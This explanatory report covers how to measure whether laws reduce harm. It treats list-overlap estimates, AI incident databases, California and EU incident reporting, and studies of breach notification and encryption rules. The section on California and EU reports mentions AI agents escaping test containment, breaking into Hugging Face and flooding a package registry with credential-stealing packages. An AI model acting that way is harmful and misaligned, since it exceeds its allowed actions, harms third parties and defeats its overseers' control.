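Suppose a regulator has a list of 120 incidents, a group of journalists has a list of 80, and 24 incidents are on both. The regulator's list contains 24 of the journalists' 80 incidents, or 30 percent. If it also contains 30 percent of all incidents, the total is 120 ÷ 0.30 = 400. In general, with *a* incidents on one list, *b* on the other and *m* on both, the estimated total is *a* × *b* ÷ *m*.

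Suppose a law raises the regulator's coverage from 30 to 45 percent while the number of incidents stays at 400. The regulator's list grows by half, to 180. It would also grow to 180 if coverage stayed at 30 percent and the number of incidents rose by half, so we can't tell better reporting from more harm using the regulator's count alone, but we can using the overlap.

| Illustrative case | Regulator's list | Journalists' list | On both | Estimated total |
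|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 120 | 80 | 24 | 400 |
| Better reporting, same harm | 180 | 80 | 36 | 400 |
| Same reporting, more harm | 180 | 120 | 36 | 600 |

The estimate depends on the lists being independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other. This often fails because dramatic incidents are more likely to be on both. Suppose 100 of the 400 incidents are dramatic and 300 are obscure. The regulator learns of 60 percent of the dramatic ones and 20 percent of the obscure ones, which again makes 120. The journalists learn of 50 percent and 10 percent, which again makes 80. But the lists now share 36 incidents instead of 24, so the formula gives a total of 267, about a third below the true number.

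A law can also make the lists less independent. If the regulator starts publishing its reports and journalists use them to find stories, more incidents will appear on both lists. If the lists have 180 and 80 incidents, with 60 on both, the estimated total is 240. The evaluator would conclude that the law had cut incidents by 40 percent, even though only the journalists' sources had changed.

The estimate is imprecise when few incidents appear on both lists, even if the lists are independent. With 24 shared incidents, the standard error of the estimated total of 400 is about 60, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 280 to 520. The evaluator also needs enough detail about each incident to tell whether two entries describe the same event.

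### What the AI records contain

No organisation counts all the harm AI does. Existing records began at different times and for different purposes, and they use different definitions of an incident.

| Record | Who reports | Since | What counts | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Volunteers and editors, mostly from news stories | 2020 | Harm or near harm involving an AI system | Newsworthiness |
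| OECD monitor | Software that scans the news | 2023 | Harm from AI, or a hazard that could plausibly cause it | Amount of news coverage |
| California incident reports | Frontier developers; the public may also report | 2026 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Narrow definition; undetected incidents |
| EU incident reports | Providers of the most advanced models | 2025 | Death, serious harm to health or property, and certain other harms | Disputed definition |
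| Vehicle crash reports | Companies that make, test or operate the vehicles | 2014 in California; 2021 nationally | Crashes involving automated driving; some driver assistance nationally | Changes in distance driven and in reporting rules |
| FTC fraud complaints | Victims | 1997 | Any consumer fraud | Victims often cannot tell whether AI was involved |
| Reports of AI-made child abuse images | Mostly online platforms | 2023 for AI-related reports | Suspected abuse material linked to generative AI | How hard platforms look |

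The AI Incident Database is a public, crowdsourced collection that had 1,200 incidents, drawn from 5,300 reports, by October 2025. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well the database tracks autonomous vehicle incidents, for which better records exist. California requires companies testing autonomous vehicles to report every collision within ten days, so the paper compares the state's monthly collision reports with the database's entries on autonomous vehicles from January 2019 to February 2025.

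The two series had a correlation of 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for late news coverage raised the correlation to at most 0.199, with a lag of two months, and this was not statistically significant. The database had no autonomous vehicle incidents in about half the months, while California recorded as many as 22 collisions in a month.

This comparison is a little unfair. The database included some incidents outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision, neither of which would appear in the state's reports on autonomous testing. It is also designed to document notable failures, not every minor collision. Still, if an AI law had halved autonomous vehicle collisions in these years, the database could not have reliably shown it.

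The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that also depends on the news. It groups articles into incidents automatically, so it can cover far more stories than volunteers can read, but an increase in coverage can still look like an increase in harm. Because both collections draw on the news, the overlap method is poorly suited to them. The databases can also prompt news coverage. Abraham and colleagues describe how the AI Incident Database published a blog post calling deepfake fraud a "default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran an article about the post under a headline that called it a study.

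### Reports to California and the EU

California has not yet published a count of its incident reports. The state's emergency services office must produce a summary every year from 1 January 2027. The state's register of required reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed nothing filed as of August 2026. The attorney general must also start publishing anonymised yearly reports based on whistleblower disclosures, according to National Law Review.

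The text of the law, reproduced by Counsel Stack, limits what anyone can learn from the summary. The summary will cover incidents that the office has "reviewed" since the previous one. The office must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public, so the total could depend partly on how many staff it has. The office must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The summary will give only anonymised totals, so only officials with access to the original reports will be able to match its incidents to those in the news, as the overlap method requires.

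A low number would be hard to interpret. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) points out that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in other platforms. The state is also suing OpenAI and alleges that the company's agents escaped containment more than 80 times, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026). Very few of these events may meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

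The definition may soon change, because the governor's November 2026 recommendations include expanding incident reporting. The amendments that the legal research group LawAI proposes with *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* would make any autonomous cyberattack by a model reportable, whether or not it hurt anyone. If California adopted such a rule, its count could go from almost zero to dozens in a year with no change in how models behave. The state could keep at least one series comparable by also classifying each new report under the old definition.

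Other changes could lower the count. LawAI expects more efficient training to produce highly capable models that fall below SB 53's computing threshold. Developers would not have to report incidents involving those models, though the law encourages them to. The law also lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, even one that does not require reports to California. If a developer took that option, the state's summary could omit its incidents even though they were still happening.

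Even an honest developer can report only the incidents it notices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes OpenAI's claim that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A company with better monitoring would find more incidents and look more dangerous. A deadline that starts only when a company discovers an incident can also discourage it from looking. LawAI therefore recommends requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, which would make the reports more complete but raise the count again.

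Voluntary disclosure has a similar effect. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* describes incidents that the company disclosed in September 2026. The number of publicly known incidents rose by six on the day of the announcement, regardless of when the behaviour took place. A competitor that disclosed nothing would look safer than OpenAI.

The EU's count has a different gap, because it is unclear which incidents companies must report. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, which LawAI notes seems to mean physical property. The European Commission's guidelines extend the definition to serious cybersecurity breaches, but they are not binding. It is also unclear how far the reporting duty covers models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office,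 but not a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a software package registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

Officials must also decide what counts as one incident. According to LawAI, about 1,200 agents were involved in the Hugging Face episode and 700 of them took part in the attack. Most people would call that one incident, but a regulator that asked for a report on each escaped agent would record hundreds.

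*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that SB 53 aims to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. If developers report more incidents in 2027 than in 2026, the law's reporting duty may therefore be working, but we can't tell from the count whether its safety duties are working too.

### Crashes, fraud and abuse images

Records in specific fields often go back further than the AI laws do. The best are vehicle crash reports, which companies must file. California also requires companies testing autonomous vehicles to report how far the vehicles drive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, has required reports of certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance since 2021. It narrowed the requirements in 2025, so the later data omit some minor crashes that the earlier data would have included. An evaluator could count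 only the crashes that both versions of the rule cover.

Fraud complaints are plentiful, but they are a poor measure of how often scammers use AI. The FTC received about 2.6 million fraud reports in 2024, roughly the same number as in 2023, while reported losses rose by about a quarter to $12.5 billion. A victim who sent money after a phone call from a "grandson" may not know whether the voice was synthetic. If news stories about voice cloning made more people suspect it, more complaints would mention AI even if scammers used it no more than before. Total losses don't depend on victims identifying the technology, but they include many frauds that no AI law could prevent.

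American online platforms must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit clearinghouse. Reports to the center involving generative AI rose from about 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. Much of that growth may be real, since the tools became cheaper and better. But federal law does not generally require platforms to search for the material, so the total can change greatly when a single large company starts scanning. The AI label can also cover images that no model made, such as old photographs of abuse that a developer finds when scanning images it has collected for training. An evaluator interested in AI-made images would need to exclude those photographs and check whether the same platforms were searching in the same way each year.

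### Harm per use

Even a perfect count would be hard to interpret when AI use is growing quickly, because total harm can rise while each use becomes safer. An evaluator needs the number of incidents to measure total harm and the rate per use to measure how safe the system is.

Abraham and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database's monthly count of autonomous vehicle incidents was almost flat between December 2020 and November 2024. When they divided the count by the miles that companies reported driving in California, the trend was downward. They conclude that more driving, rather than more dangerous driving, explains the number of incidents. The data are too noisy for much confidence in this conclusion. If the true rate had not changed, chance would still produce a trend at least this large about 27 percent of the time.

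Most uses of AI have no measure as convenient as miles driven. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues estimated use from the number of stars that people had given eight popular software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They gave older stars less weight and adjusted for public attention using Google searches for "deepfake". The raw number of incidents surged in 2023, but after these adjustments the main increase appeared in March 2022. For someone evaluating a law passed in late 2022, the choice of measure would determine whether the problem appeared to start before or after the law. Stars are also an imperfect measure of use, because people often star a project just to bookmark it, and many people make deepfakes with apps that have no stars to count.

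The unit used to calculate the incident rate can also reverse the result. Suppose incidents involving AI agents rise from 40 to 60 in a year, while the number of users grows from 1 billion to 1.2 billion and the time agents spend working grows from 10 million hours to 40 million. Incidents per billion users rise 25 percent, from 40 to 50, but incidents per million hours fall by more than 60 percent, from 4 to 1.5. Hours are probably the better measure if the danger comes from agents working unsupervised, and users may be better if it comes from people asking for dangerous information. The evaluator should choose the measure before seeing which one makes the law look more effective.

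Developers hold most of the data on use. The reporting form that SB 53 requires covers the date of an incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The form does not have to cover how much people used the model. To calculate a rate, California would also need developers to report use in a unit that stays the same from year to year, with internal and public use counted separately. The Hugging Face break-in came from internal testing, so counting it per ChatGPT user would make little sense.

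Incident rates can hide some of a law's benefit. A law that keeps a dangerous model off the market, or leads its developer to release it to fewer people, may prevent harm mainly by reducing use. Suppose a model causes 2 incidents per million hours of use, and a law cuts its use from 50 million hours to 30 million. Incidents fall from 100 to 60, but the rate stays at 2, so an evaluator who looked only at the rate would conclude that the law had no effect.

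## Finding a comparison group: studies of breach notification laws

Comparing Colorado with New Mexico gave an estimate of 8 fewer identity theft reports per 100,000 residents, but two states are too few to tell a law's effect from ordinary variation. American states adopted breach notification laws at different times between 2003 and 2018, which economists call staggered adoption. This lets researchers make many such comparisons at once, though those who have done so disagree about whether the laws work.

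### From two states to fifty

Colorado's rate of 89 in 2007 is the sum of New Mexico's starting rate (83), the initial gap between Colorado and New Mexico (9.5), the rise in New Mexico's rate (4.5), and the law's estimated effect (−8).

A regression divides up the data in the same way for any number of states and periods. With many states the parts no longer fit every number exactly, so the computer finds the values that fit best overall. Romanosky and colleagues did this with FTC complaints from 50 states over the 16 half-years from 2002 to 2009, which makes 800 observations. Slightly condensed, their equation is:

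ln(*Y*ₛₜ) = β*L*ₛₜ + γ*X*ₛₜ + θₛ + λₜ + εₛₜ

- *Y*ₛₜ is the number of identity theft complaints from state *s* in half-year *t*. Taking its natural logarithm, ln, turns the effects into approximate percentages.
- *L*ₛₜ is 1 if the state's breach notification law was in force in that half-year and 0 if it was not. β is the estimated effect of the law.
- *X*ₛₜ stands for other things that vary by state and period, known as controls, and γ for their effects. They include income, unemployment, population, fraud complaints, and laws that let people freeze their credit or see their credit report for free.
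- θₛ is the state effect, a fixed amount for whatever keeps a state's complaints high or low throughout. It corresponds to Colorado's 9.5.
- λₜ is the period effect, the change that all states share. It corresponds to the 4.5.
- εₛₜ is the error, or whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

With only Colorado and New Mexico, rates in place of logarithms and no controls, this equation gives a β of exactly −8.

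A state's complaints tend to stay unusually high or low for several periods in a row, so 800 observations contain much less information than 800 independent ones. Romanosky and colleagues therefore cluster their standard errors by state, treating each state's whole history as one unit when they calculate how far chance could move the estimate.

Romanosky and colleagues estimate β at −0.057, with a standard error of 0.020. They describe this as a 5.7 percent fall in identity theft, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 to 10 percent. (Converting the logarithm exactly gives 5.5 percent.) Their 2008 draft, which could not include the later years, found no significant effect. In the version published in 2011, they put the fall at 6.1 percent.

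The strength of the result depends on how they set up the equation:

| Estimated effect of a law (standard error) | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints per 100,000 in each half-year | −0.93 (0.82) | −1.36 (0.73) |
| Logarithm of complaints | −0.050 (0.026) | −0.057 (0.020) |

The average rate was about 32 complaints per 100,000 in each half-year, so a fall of 1.36 is about 4 percent. All four estimates are negative, but only the one in the bottom right corner is clearly distinguishable from zero. Romanosky and colleagues prefer the logarithm because the equation explains more of its variation, which is a weak reason because the two versions explain variation in different quantities. But the result doesn't seem to depend on any single state or year. When they repeated the regression leaving out one state at a time, and one year at a time from 2005 to 2009, they saw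 no extreme changes.

They found no significant change six months after a law took effect, a fall of about 3 percent after twelve months, and no significant change after eighteen. The eighteen-month result doesn't show that the effect wore off. Their summary statistics imply that each estimate covers a single half-year, so the baseline includes later periods in which the same states still had their laws.

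The 5.7 percent reduction is measured against complaints about identity theft of every kind, although the paper's abstract refers to identity theft caused by data breaches. Romanosky and colleagues correctly point out that thefts with other causes need not distort the estimated change in the number of thefts, but including them does make the percentage smaller. If a quarter of identity thefts start with firms, preventing 5.7 percent of all thefts means preventing about 23 percent of those that start with firms. That would be a large effect for laws that seem to have changed the behaviour of consumers and firms only modestly.

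### Breaches as the outcome

Vaaler and Greenwood used nearly the same equation, without the controls, to study breaches. They took yearly records from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse for the fifty states and the District of Columbia from 2005 to 2019. After a notification law, the number of breaches was about 4 percent lower, with a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The number of records exposed was slightly higher, with a standard error far larger than the estimate. Neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero.

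They then looked for an effect that might not appear in the totals. They separated hacks from employees' mistakes and health care breaches from others, removed breaches reported by state attorneys general, and tested the effect of laws that let individuals sue. None of these analyses showed a significant fall. But the laws also cause more breaches to be disclosed, so a real fall could be missing from the data.

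Vaaler and Greenwood reproduced the earlier result using identity theft complaints. Even with yearly data and no controls, they found a fall of 5.2 percent for 2005 to 2010, with a standard error of 2.1 points. For 2005 to 2019, the fall was 3.1 percent, with a standard error of 2.8 points, which is not statistically significant.

In *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* (2024), Kim, Wang and Wu studied individual firms instead of state totals and found that firms had significantly fewer breaches after the laws took effect. Both cyberattacks and breaches that originated inside the firm declined. The decline was larger among firms that relied more on sensitive customer data, where one would expect a law about customer data to matter most.

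Kim and colleagues also found that firms under the laws were more likely than other firms to appoint executives who specialise in information technology and to fix technology-related weaknesses in their internal controls. These changes could explain the fall. The fall is also hard to attribute to changes in reporting, because a disclosure law should increase the number of recorded breaches.

### Building a comparison state

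A regression compares each state with an average of the others, even if their trends differed before the law. Kesari instead uses synthetic control to build a separate comparison for each adopting state. Each comparison is a weighted average of states without the law, with weights chosen so that the average follows the adopting state as closely as possible in the years before adoption. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The estimated effect is the gap between the state and its comparison after adoption.

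The table shows how this works with invented numbers.

| Illustrative reports per 100,000 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 (law in force) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with the law | 80 | 90 | 94 | 96 |
| State A, no law | 60 | 74 | 76 | 80 |
| State B, no law | 100 | 106 | 112 | 124 |
| Half of A plus half of B | 80 | 90 | 94 | 102 |

The average of A and B matches the adopting state exactly in all three years before the law. Neither is a good match alone, because A rose faster than the adopting state in year 2 and B rose faster in year 3. In year 4 the average is 102 and the adopting state is at 96, so the estimated effect is 6 fewer reports per 100,000.

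A good fit can also be luck when there are only a few years to match. Kesari therefore leaves out states with fewer than five years of data before the law, including California, whose law dates from 2003. States with extreme rates are also hard to match, because a weighted average of other states can never be higher than the highest of them. Because many states adopted their laws at different times, Kesari uses a version of the method that balances a close match for each state against a close match for their average. It also accounts for differences in age, race, education, internet access and credit card use.

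Kesari applied this to FTC complaints from 2000 to 2020, first for each state's original breach law and then for particular provisions.

| Provision | Change in reports per 100,000 | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|
| First breach notification law | −4.50 | −5.55 |
| Firms must notify a state regulator | −10.67 | −9.58 |
| Firms must notify credit reporting agencies | −10.43 | −7.71 |
| Fixed deadline for notice | −7.88 | −9.32 |
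| Individuals may sue | −3.66 | −3.40 |
| Law covers encrypted data, for example if the key is stolen too | −15.65 | −11.46 |
| Firms may not stay silent about low-risk breaches | +5.15 | +4.91 |

These estimates have no standard errors. To judge whether chance could explain them, Kesari ran 500 simulations that assigned laws to random states at random times. The simulated effects cluster around zero and the real estimate lies "close to the tail", which suggests chance would not often produce it. Kesari does not say what share of the simulations gave an effect at least as large.

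The estimate for requiring notice to a regulator is fragile. When Kesari removed the states with poor matches, it dropped from about 10 percent to 6. Much of the difference may be due to Arizona, where the estimated fall was more than 100 reports per 100,000, compared with an average of about 11. Arizona probably should not have been in this analysis, because Kesari meant to exclude states that introduced the requirement after 2017, and the article dates Arizona's to August 2018.

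The effects of the provisions are also difficult to separate, because states often adopted several at once. On 1 July 2014, for example, Florida introduced a duty to notify the attorney general, a duty to notify credit reporting agencies and a deadline. Any fall in Florida after that date counts towards all three estimates. Adding up the percentages in the table would therefore count some reductions several times.

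The increase in the last row rests on about six states. Most of them ruled out the low-risk exception in their first breach law, so the estimate partly measures what happened after those states adopted any breach law at all. Kesari suggests that the exception may improve security, because a firm has to investigate a breach before it can claim that the risk is low. More notices could also lead more victims to complain, but Kesari doubts that this explains the increase.

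Kesari is also inconsistent about the basic law's effect on identity theft reports. The results show a fall of 5.55 percent, but the policy discussion states that there is little evidence of an effect.

| Study | Data | Outcome | Comparison | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanosky and colleagues | 50 states, 2002–2009 | Identity theft complaints | Regression with state and half-year effects | 5.7% fewer (standard error 2.0 points); 6.1% in the published article |
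| Vaaler and Greenwood | 50 states and the District of Columbia, 2005–2019 | Breaches; also identity theft complaints | Regression with state and year effects | No significant fall in breaches; 5.2% fewer complaints to 2010, 3.1% fewer (not significant) to 2019 |
| Kim and colleagues | US firms | Breaches at each firm | Difference-in-differences between firms | Significantly fewer breaches |
| Kesari | States, 2000–2020 | Identity theft complaints per 100,000 | Weighted average of states without the law | 5.55% fewer; from 11.46% fewer to 4.91% more, by provision |

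### States that legislate because theft is rising

All these comparisons could mislead if states pass breach laws in response to identity theft. Suppose a state normally has about 80 identity theft reports per 100,000 people. In one bad year the rate rises to 100, the legislature passes a law, and the next year the rate returns to 80. Researchers would credit the law with a fall of 20 that would have happened anyway. If theft was instead rising year after year, a useful law could appear to do nothing.

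Romanosky and colleagues argue that the dates of the laws were largely accidental. State legislatures meet on different schedules, and the time between a bill's filing and the law taking effect ranged from about two to thirty months. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced California's bill, attributed its passage partly to "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures". The researchers also tested whether states with more identity theft adopted laws sooner or passed them faster, and found no significant relationship.

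These tests are only partly reassuring because they mostly concern how much identity theft a state had. The state effect θₛ already accounts for a state that always has a lot of it. States where theft was rising or falling unusually fast before the law could still bias the estimate. The paper's graphs show rates rising before adoption in every group, with the largest increase in the states that adopted in 2005.

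Vaaler and Greenwood address this more directly. They estimate a separate difference for each year before and after a law. If states with and without laws were on parallel paths, the differences before adoption should be close to zero. For identity theft complaints, they are all within about 3 percent of zero. But their standard errors are between 4 and 7 points, so a drift as large as the 5 percent effect in question could go unnoticed.

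Synthetic control deals with the same problem by using a comparison that matches the adopting state's earlier path, including any rise. It cannot show that the two would have kept matching without the law. A state may also respond to a bad year with several measures at once, such as a breach law and more police work on fraud. None of these methods can separate the law's effect from the effects of unrecorded measures taken at the same time.

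### When early adopters serve as controls

Staggered adoption causes a problem that economists did not widely recognise until around 2021. The regression compares states that adopt a law with states whose law does not change in the same period, including states that already have one. States that already have a law make poor controls if its effect there is still growing.

Suppose a law lowers complaints by 5 per 100,000 in its first year and by 15 in its second, and nothing else changes.

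| Illustrative reports per 100,000 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A (law from year 2) | 100 | 95 | 85 |
| State B (law from year 3) | 100 | 100 | 95 |

Between years 1 and 2, complaints fall by 5 in A and do not change in B, which gives the correct first-year effect. But the regression also compares the states between years 2 and 3, when B adopts the law that A already has. Complaints then fall by 5 in B and by 10 in A, so B's law appears to have raised complaints by 5. With these six numbers, the regression gives an effect of exactly zero, even though the law reduced complaints in both states. If the effect faded with time instead of growing, the regression would overstate the reduction.

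Vaaler and Greenwood checked for this bias by splitting their estimate for exposed records into its component comparisons.

| Comparison | Weight | Change in the logarithm of records exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Early adopters with states that had not yet adopted | 15% | −1.52 |
| Late adopters with earlier adopters | 47% | +0.59 |
| Adopters with states that had laws from the start of the data | 38% | +0.24 |

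Their overall estimate of +0.15 is the weighted average of these comparisons. They conclude that the weighting is not a problem, but 85 percent of the weight falls on comparisons with states that already had laws. Only the comparison in the top row is free of this bias, and it implies 78 percent fewer records exposed.

That figure is not credible as an effect of the laws, because it has no standard error and one giant breach can greatly change a state's total. Vaaler and Greenwood also repeated the analysis using only states without a law as controls, and again found no clear fall in exposed records. The bias therefore probably does not explain that result, but the split is less reassuring than they suggest.

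Their results for identity theft are more suggestive. The overall estimate for 2005 to 2019 is a fall of 3.1 percent. The estimates for each year after adoption range from a fall of about 3 percent in the first year to almost 10 percent after ten years, and all are larger than the overall figure. We would expect this pattern if the effect grew and early adopters were serving as controls. However, the later estimates are very imprecise, and when Vaaler and Greenwood used only states without a law as controls, they still found no lasting significant fall.

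The estimate of Romanosky and colleagues could suffer from the same bias, in either direction. Five states still had no law at the end of their data, so some of their comparisons were free of this bias throughout the period. Kesari avoids the problem by comparing only with states that don't have the law. But the last states to adopt, such as Alabama and South Dakota, then drop out of the analysis because no states remain to compare them with.

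Dating a law too late can have a similar effect, because the researcher then treats a state that already has a law as if it had none. Romanosky and colleagues date the first breach laws of Florida and Texas to 2005, Connecticut's to 2006 and Vermont's to 2007. Vaaler and Greenwood list 2014 for Florida, 2009 for Texas, and 2012 for Connecticut and Vermont. According to Kesari's list of provisions, Florida, Connecticut and Vermont began requiring notice to the attorney general in those later years, so the later dates probably mark amendments.

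If Vaaler and Greenwood used these dates in their regressions, about two dozen of their 765 observations wrongly count as having no law. They include some from two of the largest states, and the error would tend to hide a real effect. Kesari's article may have the same problem, since it describes Texas and Florida as late adopters.

### Laws that reach across state lines

Breach laws are prone to spillovers because a firm's duty to notify depends on where its customers live. National firms therefore came under a breach law when California's took effect in 2003, and any benefit to their customers in other states makes the measured effect too small.

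If a law cut identity theft by 8 percent in the state that passed it and by 3 percent everywhere else, a comparison between states would show a reduction of only about 5 percent, because the period effect λₜ removes any change that all states share. In the extreme case, California's law could have improved security across the country, making every later law appear to do nothing.

In one of two checks, Romanosky and colleagues weighted each state's identity theft by the state's share of interstate commerce in 2002, and got the same estimate and standard error as before. The results had to be the same, because multiplying a state's complaints by a fixed number adds a constant to their logarithm, which changes only the state effect θₛ and leaves β as it was.

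Their other, more useful check was whether a new law had less effect when more states already had one. That should happen if most of the benefit spreads nationally, but they found no significant sign of it.

Vaaler and Greenwood repeated their analysis without companies that had ever been in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large listed companies, because smaller firms are more likely to have all their customers in one state. They found about 5 percent fewer breaches instead of 4, with a standard error still above 11 points. Many companies outside the index also sell nationally, so this removes only part of the problem. A stricter test would keep only businesses with local customers, as the study of web server software did.

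Spillover also matters for studies of individual firms. If a researcher treats a firm as covered only once its home state adopts a law, a national firm based in Alabama would count as uncovered until 2018, even though it had been required to notify Californians of breaches for fifteen years. Kesari's data are not detailed enough to separate local from national effects.

### Why the results differ

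The sharpest contrast, between fewer identity thefts and no fewer breaches, comes from the choice of outcome. Vaaler and Greenwood applied the same method to both outcomes for 2005 to 2010 and found that identity theft complaints fell by 5.2 percent while breaches rose by about 8 percent (standard error 13 points). Both results could be right, because notices may have helped people protect themselves after a breach without making breaches rarer, or breaches may have become rarer while firms disclosed more of them.

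The choice of period affects the results for identity theft less than it seems to. The estimated fall is 5.2 percent in data up to 2010 and 3.1 percent in data up to 2019. Because only the first estimate is statistically significant, Vaaler and Greenwood infer that the early benefit did not last, but the two estimates differ by less than the standard error of the second. The later years also add little information about the effect of a state's first notification law. Only five states still lacked one by the end of 2009, so most of the extra data come from states whose law did not change.

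Kesari estimated a fall of 5.55 percent, and Vaaler and Greenwood estimated a fall of 3.1 percent. Both studies used the same source of complaints over similar periods, so the gap comes mainly from their methods and possibly from the dates they assigned to the laws. The estimates are compatible, since Vaaler and Greenwood's confidence interval runs from a fall of about 8 percent to a rise of about 2 percent, which includes Kesari's estimate.

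The disagreement about breaches is harder to resolve. Kim and colleagues found a significant fall and Vaaler and Greenwood did not, although both studies counted breaches and used difference-in-differences. The main difference is that Kim and colleagues followed firms rather than state totals. A state's total includes breaches at government agencies, and it can rise simply because more organisations start to hold personal data. Firm-level data avoid these problems and let a researcher check whether the firms with the most customer data changed the most. The firm-level result is therefore somewhat more persuasive, provided the comparison firms were not already under another state's law.

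The three estimates for identity theft agree in direction, but they are not independent because they all use FTC complaints. If breach laws changed how readily victims complain, all three would be wrong in the same direction.

There is less agreement on which provisions work. Kesari compares the results with those of Sullivan and Maniff (2016), who used a regression on data up to 2015 to relate identity theft rates to the provisions in each state's law. Both studies found less identity theft where firms must notify regulators and credit reporting agencies, and where individuals can sue. But Sullivan and Maniff associated encryption rules, deadlines and the low-risk exception with more identity theft, while Kesari found that each reduced it.

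Kesari attributes the difference to five extra years of data and a different method. Sullivan and Maniff looked at which provisions tended to accompany high or low rates of identity theft, so a state that added a deadline because it had a lot of identity theft could make deadlines look harmful. Kesari's comparison with each state's own earlier path is less prone to that mistake. But it still can't separate the effects of provisions adopted together, so a state deciding whether to add a deadline or an encryption rule has little reliable evidence about what either would do by itself.

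## Testing rules that require specific safeguards

Unlike a breach notification law, a security mandate requires specific safeguards before anything goes wrong. Hydari and colleagues call this ex-ante regulation.

A mandate is usually harder to evaluate than other rules, even though it spells out what firms must do. The evaluator has to find out whether the mandate made firms adopt a safeguard, and whether the safeguard then reduced harm. Most studies address only the second question, by comparing firms that have the safeguard with firms that don't. But firms that adopt a safeguard early tend to differ from the rest in other ways that affect their breaches. Some firms adopt it only nominally, buying the software or writing the policy without changing how they work. A firm with better security may also detect attacks it would once have missed, which can make its record look worse.

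### Encryption and lost laptops

Much of the evidence comes from American hospitals, because an industry survey records which computer systems each one uses. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, used the survey to test encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. They followed 4,325 hospitals from 2005 to 2008 and matched them to a list of breaches that volunteers compiled from news stories and state records. In an average year, 1.9 percent of the hospitals had a publicised breach.

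Miller and Tucker found that hospitals using encryption were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a data breach in a given year than hospitals without it, after adjusting only for differences between states and years. Adjusting for size, pay and similar characteristics reduced the gap to 0.6 points, and adjusting for the hospitals' other computer systems reduced it to 0.4 (95 percent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.65). So about two-thirds of the original gap reflected other differences between hospitals that used encryption and those that didn't. The rest could too, because no survey records everything that makes a hospital's data worth stealing.

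To get closer to cause and effect, Miller and Tucker looked for an instrumental variable, meaning something that pushed hospitals towards encryption without affecting breaches in any other way. They chose an exception in many breach notification laws, under which a firm need not notify anyone about the loss of encrypted data, even if the thief also has the key. The share of hospitals using encryption rose from 38 percent before the law to 52 percent after it in states whose law contained the exception, but only from 50 to 54 percent in states whose law lacked it. Where the notification law did not apply to hospitals, the exception made no clear difference to adoption, which suggests that it caused the extra increase elsewhere.

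With this method, encryption raised the chance of a breach by an estimated 1.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.0 to 1.9. That interval looks too narrow. Even if all 4,325 hospitals were subject to the exception, it would have changed the behaviour of only about one in nine, and a 1.5-point effect on those hospitals would add about seven breaches a year. The yearly total is about 80, and chance alone would typically move it by more than seven. Much of the precision probably comes from the statistical model's assumptions rather than from the laws. A simpler version of the model gave coefficients that Miller and Tucker call "implausibly large".

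The increase was in lost equipment and fraud, with no clear change in theft. Miller and Tucker speculate that staff take less care of a laptop when they believe nobody else can read its data, and that managers who have encrypted their data become complacent about which employees can open it. Encryption also fails when people are careless with the key. In 2006 a thief took a laptop from a Detroit nurse's vehicle. It held records on 28,400 patients, and the nurse had kept the username and password with it.

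A bigger limitation is that the study counts publicised losses, not harm to patients. A lost laptop whose data nobody can read counts the same as one that exposes thousands of records. Encryption is mainly meant to make lost data useless, so counting losses misses most of the expected benefit. Miller and Tucker think it very likely that encryption limits the harm when someone steals data.

The study tests the effect of encryption, not of a law requiring it. Federal health rules let a hospital skip encryption if its own risk analysis did not justify it, and state laws only encouraged encryption by exempting encrypted data from breach notification. Still, hospitals that encrypt to avoid having to notify people may resemble those that would encrypt only because a law required it. Miller and Tucker suggest that such hospitals encrypt less thoroughly than hospitals that want to protect their data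 anyway. They argue against exempting all encrypted data from notification, and Kesari (2024) later found fewer identity theft reports where notification laws covered encrypted data.

### Safeguards on paper

The hospital survey asked whether a hospital used encryption but not how much of its data it encrypted, so a hospital that encrypted one server could give the same answer as one that encrypted every laptop. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) tried to separate real adoption from what they call symbolic adoption, which they compare to putting an alarm company's sticker on a house that has no alarm. Their examples include using an outdated form of wireless encryption and installing a system without training the staff.

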